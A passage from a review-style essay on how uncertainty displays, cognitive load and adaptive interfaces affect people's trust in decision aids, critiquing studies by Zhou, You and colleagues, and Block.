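The uncertainty display was most useful when the task was hardest. This may not contradict Zhou and colleagues, because the shorter viewing time that made the task harder may also have lowered memory load. Students who saw the numbers for 0.2 seconds took in only two or three of them, so they had little to remember while they read the label and the tip. Those who had 3.2 seconds could see all ten and had much more to remember.

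The label may also have improved performance less than it seems. The quality of the tips stayed the same for a whole block of trials when the label was on the screen, but changed at random from trial to trial when it wasn't. Students with the label could therefore also learn how good the tips were by comparing them with the numbers they remembered. Antifakos and colleagues measured performance rather than trust, so their results can't show whether students who benefited from the label also trusted the aid more.

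### When the display adds to the load

An uncertainty display can itself add to cognitive load. In *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, You, Yang and Li (2022) ran five experiments in which people generally followed advice from an algorithm more than identical advice from a person. This preference weakened when people saw the algorithm's performance in a more elaborate format, but not when they saw a summary of its past errors. The researchers think the more elaborate format probably took more effort to process, which made people less willing to take the advice.

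This fits Zhou and colleagues' idea that people distrust what they cannot easily process. But the elaborate format also gave people more information about the algorithm's errors, which may have given some of them good reason to follow the algorithm less. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing everyone the same information in an easy and a difficult layout.

Cognitive load does not always reduce trust when there is no uncertainty to display. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports slightly stronger trust in a robot in high-load tasks than in low-load ones, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0494).

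### Displays that adapt to load

Zhou and colleagues recommend avoiding overlapping bands or showing them only when load is low. They also propose an interface that monitors users' trust and load and adapts to them. Zhou, Luo and Chen describe this as a loop in which software estimates the user's current trust from ratings, physiological signals and behaviour such as mouse movements. It then adjusts the model's settings or the way it presents predictions, and measures the user's response in the next task.

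This loop is meant to increase trust, which is not always desirable. If a pilot is busy and an icing detector is only 55% confident, hiding that uncertainty might keep the pilot's trust high when there is good reason for doubt. The software would need to aim for a level of trust that matches the prediction's reliability, which requires well-calibrated confidence. The pilot could also misread a blank display, as with an aid that abstains.

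Measuring load accurately enough is difficult too. In the experiment with noisy pictures, brain signals distinguished the easiest pictures from the hardest 79% of the time. Suppose software in a cockpit detected overload with the same accuracy, and the pilot was overloaded 10% of the time. The software would hide the uncertainty about 27% of the time (0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.21), and in about 70% of those cases the pilot would have had enough attention to use it.

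*Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization* (Block, 2013) takes almost the opposite approach. As load increases, Block's system removes the least relevant elements from the screen. Block argues that information about uncertainty may matter more to a decision than ordinary data, so it need not be removed first. For example, a dispatcher tracking a vehicle may need to know that the driver has switched off the GPS more urgently than they need routine position reports.

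Block tested the adaptive uncertainty display with 24 volunteers acting as dispatchers. They watched an overhead view of a scene and responded to threats while approving or reporting items on a list of activities. With the adaptive display, they were more accurate, responded faster and were more satisfied than with a standard interface.

Block calls the results conclusive, but the new interface both showed uncertainty and adapted to load, so either change could have produced the benefit. A third interface that always showed uncertainty would have helped to separate them. It would also help to include a version that hides uncertainty under load, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and to vary how often the system is right. Researchers could then see which display leads busy people to accept good advice and reject bad advice, regardless of how they rate their trust.
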